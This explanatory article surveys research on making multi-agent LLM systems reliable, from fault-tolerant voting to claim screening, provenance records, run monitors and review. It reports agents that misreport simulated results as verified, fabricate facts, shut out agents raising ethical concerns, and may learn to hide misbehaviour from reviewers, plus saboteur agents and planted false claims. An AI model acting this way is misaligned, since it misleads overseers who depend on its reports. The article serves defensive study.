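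It makes more sense to count faults separately for each question, but the number of faulty agents will then exceed the protocol's limit on some questions. If four agents are each wrong on 10% of questions and use a protocol that tolerates one fault, two or more of them will be wrong on 5.2% of questions. With ten such agents and a limit of three faults, the number of faults exceeds the limit on 1.3% of questions. These figures assume that the agents' errors are independent. If all the agents rely on a tool that misleads them all when it fails, every failure of the tool will exceed the limit.

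The number of faulty agents can also grow during a task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another. An accidental error also makes more agents faulty when they adopt it.

Differences in wording also complicate majority voting, which works for processors because non-faulty ones produce identical outputs from the same input. Two non-faulty language models may express the same answer as "400 by Friday" and "Yes, the full order will arrive on the 5th", which a program that compares text will count as different answers. He and Yu assume a fixed procedure that groups answers with the same practical meaning. Designing one takes judgment, because treating "yes" and "yes, if you order before noon" as the same loses the condition, while treating them as different may leave a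 group that broadly agrees without a majority.

The relaying step needs exact copies too, so ordinary software should forward the original answers instead of letting models reword them.

A further assumption is that every agent's vote should count equally. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) describes four self-driving vehicles at a junction that disagree about whether there is a pedestrian. The paper ranks the vehicles by distance and viewing angle, and a vehicle changes its conclusion only when all the better-placed vehicles it consults contradict it. The equivalent in purchasing would be to rank an agent that counts the stock on the shelf above any number of agents that read the database. However, the manufacturer often can't tell how a remote agent gets its figures.

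### Do language-model agents agree at all?

Small models often fail to agree even when none of them is faulty and it doesn't matter what they agree on. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers within 50 rounds. In each round, every agent proposed a number, explained its choice and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two-thirds of the agents voted to stop and all the honest agents then held the same number, one that an honest agent had started with.

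In 600 runs with no faulty agents, only 41.6% succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3 14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3 8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four agents succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). Removing a warning that some agents might be malicious raised the larger model's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4%.

The researchers then added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents, and success fell further. The groups usually ran out of time and rarely stopped on a bad result. With four saboteurs, the two-thirds rule requires eight of the twelve agents to vote to stop, so if no saboteur does, one hesitant honest agent can hold up the rest. The saboteurs couldn't tell different agents different things, so the test left out the hardest part of the Byzantine problem.

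A few lines of code would solve the version without saboteurs in one round, for example by having every agent take the lowest number proposed. The results are therefore a reason to let software handle agreement, but they are only weak evidence about how well today's much stronger models would do.

Anand and Pappas tested such a combination of software and models, using the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Fifteen honest agents again had to agree on a number from 0 to 50, while saboteurs pushed their proposals towards the top or bottom of the range. In classical theory, agreement is achievable with up to seven saboteurs. The unaided agents agreed in seven of ten trials with no saboteurs, one of ten with two saboteurs, and three of ten with four.

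Adding a filter from classical control theory then raised agreement to about 100%. Before an agent sees the proposals, software removes the B highest and the B lowest, where B is the number of saboteurs. With one saboteur, for example, 20, 22, 23, 25 and 50 become 22, 23 and 25. Agreement also reached 100% when the software always removed six from each end, although there were only zero, two or four saboteurs. A designer therefore needs to know only an upper limit on the number of saboteurs.

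The filter produces agreement, which was all the test required, but it could easily remove the correct value. If four agents report stock of 500, 500, 500 and 120, and only the agent reporting 120 counted the shelf, trimming the highest and lowest reports discards that count.

### Do language models tolerate more faults?

Several studies report that groups of AI agents can function with more than a third of their members faulty. Anand and Pappas's filter also kept working beyond the classical limit. They explain that this doesn't contradict the theory, because the bound means only that every protocol can be defeated by some strategy. Their saboteurs used a crude one, proposing extreme numbers that the filter is built to remove. Proposals within the honest range might have got past it.

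A protocol can also tolerate more faults if it guarantees less. *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2024), short for "Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem", requires only that at least k agents act together or that none do. Suppose a supplier offers a bulk price if at least three of five factories order, and a sixth agent is faulty. Three factories want to order. If each factory orders after counting four yeses, the faulty agent can say yes to two of them and no to the third. Those two then order without the third and pay full price.

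Mao and colleagues prevent this with repeated rounds. An agent stays in only if it counts at least k + t yeses (four in this case), where t is the number of faulty agents. In the last round, it needs only k. After the faulty agent's trick, only two factories are still in. In the next round they can count at most three yeses, including the faulty agent's, so they drop out. The trick works only if that round is the last, and a shared random source keeps the number of rounds secret. If the last round is equally likely to be any of ten, the faulty agent succeeds at most 10% of the time.

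This protocol can cope with almost half of the agents being faulty. In simulated games with attackers trained to do maximum damage, teams kept 96% to 100% of their normal performance in seven of eight settings and 51.5% in the other. The players were reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. Mao and colleagues suggest that prompts could get language models to follow the protocol, but they didn't test this.

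*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) requires only that faulty agents be a minority. One group of agents proposes answers, another scores them, and all agents sign their messages. A limit of about half is consistent with classical results for signed messages.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports success with six "malicious" agents out of seven, or 85.7%. The "malicious" agents had the same helpful instructions as the "honest" agent but ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4o mini. The questions were ten school mathematics problems and ten safety questions, chosen because strong models tend to do better on them than weak ones.

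The six weaker agents were supposed to be malicious, but on the mathematics problems most of them had the right answer before any discussion. Between 63% and 71% of first answers were correct, compared with a maximum of one in seven (14.3%) if all six had been wrong. On the safety questions, where first answers were much worse, the group's final success rate ranged from 10% in a star network with a weak agent at the centre to 90% in one with the strong agent there.

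Zheng and colleagues then weighted answers by confidence. Each agent adopted the answer of any neighbour that was more confident, and the group chose the answer with the highest average confidence. When agents stated their own confidence, the group got 90% to 100% of the mathematics problems right but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions. In another version, a classifier trained on examples marked right or wrong estimated confidence from the model's hidden state. When one Llama 3.1 agent was right and six Llama 3 agents were wrong, the group chose the right answer every time.

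That is an impressive result for picking out the best answer, but the agents often didn't agree with each other. In the star with a weak agent at the centre, only two of the seven agents ended up with the right answer, yet the run counted as a success. Agreement in the classical sense also couldn't be tested in a group with only one sound agent, because it means agreement among sound agents.

| Work | Faulty share | What faulty agents did | How the group combined answers | What counted as success |
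|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport and colleagues, unsigned | under 1/3 | anything | majority of relayed values | sound agents agree and use a sound sender's value |
| Mao and colleagues | under 1/2 | sent any message to anyone | equal votes over a secret number of rounds | at least k agents act, or none |
| Anand and Pappas, filtered | over 1/3 | proposed extreme numbers | extremes removed, then each model chose | honest agents hold the same number |
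| Zheng and colleagues | 6/7 | gave a weaker model's sincere answers | highest average confidence | the group's answer is correct |

Weighting votes by stated confidence could tolerate less sabotage than a plain vote, because a single agent that always claims a confidence of 1.00 would win whenever no other agent was fully certain. Lee and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that rely on self-reported confidence or on a leader, and propose that each agent filter its neighbours' answers for itself. An honest but overconfident agent, such as a stock agent that is completely sure of last week's count, could do similar damage.

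## Checking messages before they are used

Votes and agreement protocols combine messages without establishing whether any of them is true. To establish that, a receiver has to check a message against something other than another agent's word, and the check is useful only if it can detect the kind of error that occurs. When the stock agent reports that there are enough bearings, it is wrong about eight times in 100. With the success rates assumed earlier for each step, about five of those eight errors come from wrong counts in the database, and the other three come from the agent's own mistakes.

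### Five kinds of check

Each check in the table, from format checks to tests and proofs, establishes more about a message than the one above it. Review by another model is listed last because it can find almost any kind of error but guarantees nothing.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | the message has the right shape | missing fields, text in place of a number | any wrong value in the right shape | almost nothing |
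| Comparison with known facts | the message fits what the receiver already knows | contradictions of existing records | new claims, and errors in the records | a lookup, and keeping the records current |
| Running the tool or calculation again | the tool really gives this result | misread or invented results, slips in arithmetic | faults that the tool repeats | another call, and access to the tool |
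| Test or proof | the result has a stated property | failures of that property | everything the property leaves out | writing the test or proof, and sometimes waiting |
| Review by another model | another model found no fault | poor reasoning, ignored evidence | errors the reviewer shares or can't see | model calls and false alarms |

Suppose the orchestrator requires every stock reply to contain a part number, a whole number of pieces, a warehouse and a time. The stock agent reads an outdated entry and replies "6204, 500, Leeds, Monday 6 a.m." Every field has the right form, so the reply passes, although only 120 bearings are on the shelf. Even meaningless values can pass. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that gave a tool dummy text, such as "path_to_local_copy" instead of a real file path, and the tool then reported success.

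Software can also check an agent's log. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) treats a missing mandatory tool call as a warning sign. This check would catch a stock agent that reported a count without querying the database, but only the supplier can see that agent's log.

Comparing the order reader's message with the factory's request would catch its mistake of writing 40 instead of 400. The orchestrator has much less to compare a stock count with. It may know that the supplier has never held more than 2,000 of these bearings, but 500 is well below that.

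Running the database query again would catch most of the three errors in 100 that the stock agent introduces. It would miss the five that come from the database, because the database would return the same wrong count. The manufacturer can't run the query itself, and asking the stock agent again would catch only random errors.

A test tries out the result itself. Developers can run a program on sample inputs, or prove mathematically that it behaves correctly on every input, but either method checks only the property they chose. For example, a program could prove that a delivery plan never overloads a lorry, even if the plan includes bearings that don't exist. The closest thing to a test of the stock count is to have the supplier's staff take 400 bearings off the shelf and reserve them. That would catch all eight errors, but it takes staff time.

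To estimate how many real failures each kind of check could have caught, Wang and colleagues had Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. For each run, Claude judged which checks would have detected the original error and been able to act on it. The table shows some of the results.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
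|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task requirements fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Recording the source of each fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |

The independent judge can catch the most failures because the evidence was usually in the log. In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

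Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the figures show what the controls could have detected, which is more than they would have prevented. Wang and colleagues also found that an agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one.

### Screening messages claim by claim

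Xie and colleagues designed a layer of software that can stop a false claim as well as notice it. It sits between the agents, leaves their connections unchanged and handles each message in five steps:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims that someone could check separately.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a list of confirmed claims. It labels the claim green if the list supports it, red if the list contradicts it and yellow if the list does neither.
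3. The software decides which yellow claims to verify. The Speed setting verifies none, Balanced verifies those from influential agents such as hubs and summarisers, and Strict verifies all of them. Verification means retrieving outside evidence and having a model judge it, after which the claim turns green or red or stays yellow.
4. If any claim is red, the software holds the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it drops the claims that are still red. It forwards yellow claims with a warning tag.
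5. The software records each claim's source and time, and which other claims it supports or contradicts. Only confirmed claims count as known facts when the next message arrives.

Suppose the orchestrator writes to the approving agent, "The factory wants 40 bearings and the supplier has 500." If the factory's request is on the confirmed list, the 40 is red and the message goes back to the orchestrator for correction. The 500 is yellow, so the corrected message reaches the approving agent with a warning about that number.

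Xie and colleagues tested the layer on agents connected in a chain, a mesh and a star by planting false claims in their messages. Some claims were plainly worded and others looked official or urgent. They compared the layer with three other defences. The first had each agent review its own message before sending it. The second, AGrail, checked whole messages and replaced unsafe ones with a placeholder. The third, a control-flow guard, restricted which agent could act next.

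| Defence | Final output free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable output | Time per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 s |
| Claim screening, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Claim screening, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Claim screening, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

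The "at least 89%" that Xie and colleagues report is an average over frameworks and kinds of claim. The lowest single result was 58%, for official-looking claims in the star with the Speed setting. The averages also include plainly worded claims, which rarely spread even without a defence. For the disguised claims alone, the three settings average 86%, 90% and 93%, while self-review falls to 6%, apparently because an agent that has accepted a false claim finds little reason to remove it on a second reading.

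Blocking was essential. When the researchers kept the screening but removed the step that holds and returns messages, only 3.1% of outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence. That version also used about 35,000 tokens per run, nearly five times as many as a run with no defence.

These results probably overstate how well the layer would handle honest errors about remote facts. It checked messages against a knowledge base that the researchers built. A manufacturer has no such source for the supplier's stock, so the stock count would stay yellow even on Strict.

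Step 2 can also go wrong. On a small set of hand-labelled claims, the comparison model wrongly passed 2.3% of the unsupported ones, and GPT-4o mini passed 20.5%. If a wrong claim gets onto the confirmed list, the layer can then block messages that correct it. For example, if "500 in stock" is confirmed, a later message with the correct count of 120 would be red, and the software would send it back.

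### Keeping a record of sources

The record in step 5 is a form of provenance. For a stock count, a useful record would contain the database and query, the time of the last update, the agent that ran the query, and every later message that used the result.

A record of each claim's source makes it possible to reject claims that have none. In the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, recording sources was most often the most direct control, mainly because agents had made up facts or lookups. A rule against storing claims without a source would have blocked most of these fabrications.

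A record can also show that two agreeing agents relied on the same database, so the orchestrator doesn't count the same evidence twice. If someone finds that 400 was changed to 40, the record lists everything that needs correcting. In the network example from Chergui and colleagues, one agent's unsupported figure influenced another agent's figure, which then passed inspection. A record of what the second agent had read would have shown the influence.

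Some wrong answers come from the software around the agents. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. People who later labelled the failures blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. A record of sources would have shown them that the answer didn't come from an agent.

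However, a complete record can lead back to a wrong source, and for a remote agent the supplier's software writes the record.

### Spotting a failing agent during a run

Some researchers monitor the agents themselves to stop a run before a wrong message does harm. An early example, *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025), used a game similar to *Guess Who?*. One agent knew what the culprit looked like and another had descriptions of ten suspects. They exchanged information until the first agent accused someone, which ended the game.

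Whenever an agent named a suspect, the monitor measured how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. A simple classifier, trained on earlier games, used these measurements to predict whether the game would succeed. If success looked unlikely, the software restarted the conversation. Agents running on Qwen2.5 72B found the culprit in 59.8% of games without a monitor, 70.1% when each agent's monitor could trigger one restart and 72.2% when it could trigger two. Across both versions of the game, monitored games took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many turns.

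Barbi and colleagues examined 50 alarms in games played by Llama 3.1 70B. An agent had shared false information in 48% of them, and the researchers found nothing wrong in 24%. Resetting only the agent that triggered the alarm didn't help (56.6%), presumably because the earlier messages remained in the conversation.

Later monitors read the text of a run instead of the model's probabilities. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide after every step whether to continue or raise an alarm, and to name the step and agent at fault. Its training data included pairs of logs that were identical except that only one contained the step with the decisive error. The model identified such errors better than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its estimates of where they occurred were off by about a third as much as the best rival's.

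Uncertainty has proved a poor early warning of wrong answers on long tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents running on five open-weight models state their confidence after every step of difficult research questions. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.85, where 0.50 is chance. No measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete.

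Li and colleagues got better results by letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence was low than by interrupting it. The likely reason is that agents kept changing direction, and low confidence in a search that the agent later abandons is weak evidence about its final answer. On one set of web-research questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run.

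This is consistent with the earlier result, because an agent about to accuse a suspect is close to its final answer, which is when uncertainty is most informative. For the purchasing team, the best time to ask the stock agent how sure it is would therefore be just before placing the order. Such a prediction still doesn't replace checking the claim. *Dream2Discern* (2026), which describes another monitor of this kind, warns that the monitor's predictions can be wrong and don't certify that a run is safe.

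### Who is responsible for checking

A team can have the tools to check its work and still not use them. *Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency of people in a group to do less about a problem because someone else might deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in agents by giving identical jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, with a manager dividing the work among eight coders.

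One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models, and 5 points or less with the two weakest. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. On a second job, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points.

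In the logs, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, found harmful results less often and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

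| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for most of the single agent's advantage, which suggests teams did worse largely because nobody took charge of the whole program. The *safety lead* was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any part of it. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, set out what the whole system had to achieve. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it made them more cautious in their own parts of it.

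Review by a partner, the other coders or the manager didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The lead alone and the document alone each gave uneven results. Combining them was the most reliable arrangement on both jobs, although one model's teams still scored 8 points below a single agent on the recommender.

The evidence for the cause is weaker than that for the remedy. The researchers didn't assign the three behaviours at random, and on the recommender these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents ran on Claude models.

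A team may also ignore an agent that does find a problem. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) describes consulting teams in which some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Their colleagues kept working on their own tasks and then left the concerned agents out of later emails. The manufacturer could avoid this by making one agent responsible for comparing the final order with the factory's request, and giving it the power to stop the order.

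Anthropic used a similar division of duties in August 2026, when 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, but a separate *arbiter* agent made the final decision on whether each finding was valid and new. Agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, using 27 million tokens. Independent agents assigned to fixed sections of the code found 21, using 6.5 million tokens. In those sections, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

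Anthropic didn't run the 45 agents without an arbiter, so the comparison doesn't show how much the arbiter contributed. One advantage of the design is that the deciding agent has no finding of its own to defend. The design also suits security flaws, because an arbiter can often test a claimed flaw by trying to exploit it, whereas an arbiter for stock counts would need some way to check the actual stock.

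### Reviewers that share the sender's blind spots

A common objection to review by another model is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the sender. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%.

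The objection is therefore partly right, because a second review by the same model adds less. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer. Using a different model isn't enough by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

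The reviews also produced many false alarms. Song scored them by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that match a planted error. Claude's fresh-session reviews scored 28.6%. If a reviewer with that score finds a third of the planted errors, about three in four of its findings are something else, though a few of these may be real flaws. The study is small, and its records of the Claude reviews don't include the raw output.

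Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it checks, ideally from a different family, because copies of one model can go wrong together. Anderson's main concern is misbehaviour, and the paper warns that agents trained against a reviewing model may learn to hide bad behaviour from it.

For honest errors, giving the checker different evidence probably matters more than using a different model. Even a copy of the order reader could catch the misread 40 if it read the factory's original request in a fresh session.

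### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth using if the losses it prevents exceed the gains it forgoes and its own cost. Let q be the share of reports that are right, d the share of wrong reports that the check catches, a the share of right reports that it wrongly rejects, and c its cost. If the orchestrator would otherwise buy, and drops every order that fails the check, the average benefit per order is

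d(1 − q) × £1,200 − aq × £300 − c.

For the stock agent, with q = 92%, this comes to £96d − £276a − c. A check that caught every wrong report and never rejected a right one would be worth up to £96. A reviewer that catches 57% of wrong reports prevents an average loss of about £54, but if it rejects more than 20% of the right ones, the orchestrator would do better without it. The orchestrator could reduce the loss from rejecting right reports by investigating rejected reports instead of dropping the orders.

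The cost of model calls hardly matters at these stakes. At an assumed price of £5 per million tokens, a usable output under the Strict setting costs about 29p. False alarms, staff time and delay matter more. A purchase due on Friday can wait four minutes for screening, but an agent that controls a running machine may not be able to.

Suppose a reliable count of the shelf costs £40. For common parts, where 97.5% of reports are right, the count prevents an average loss of only £30, so it isn't worth doing. For specialist parts, where 70% are right, the orchestrator shouldn't buy without a count. If it counts first and buys only when the bearings are there, it gains an average of 0.7 × £300 − £40 = £170 per report.

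A second check adds value only by catching errors that the first one misses. If running the query again has already caught the three errors in 100 that come from the agent, the count can catch only the five that come from the database. This reduces the count's value across all parts from £96 to £60 per order, which still exceeds its £40 cost. A second check that used the same database again would be worth almost nothing.
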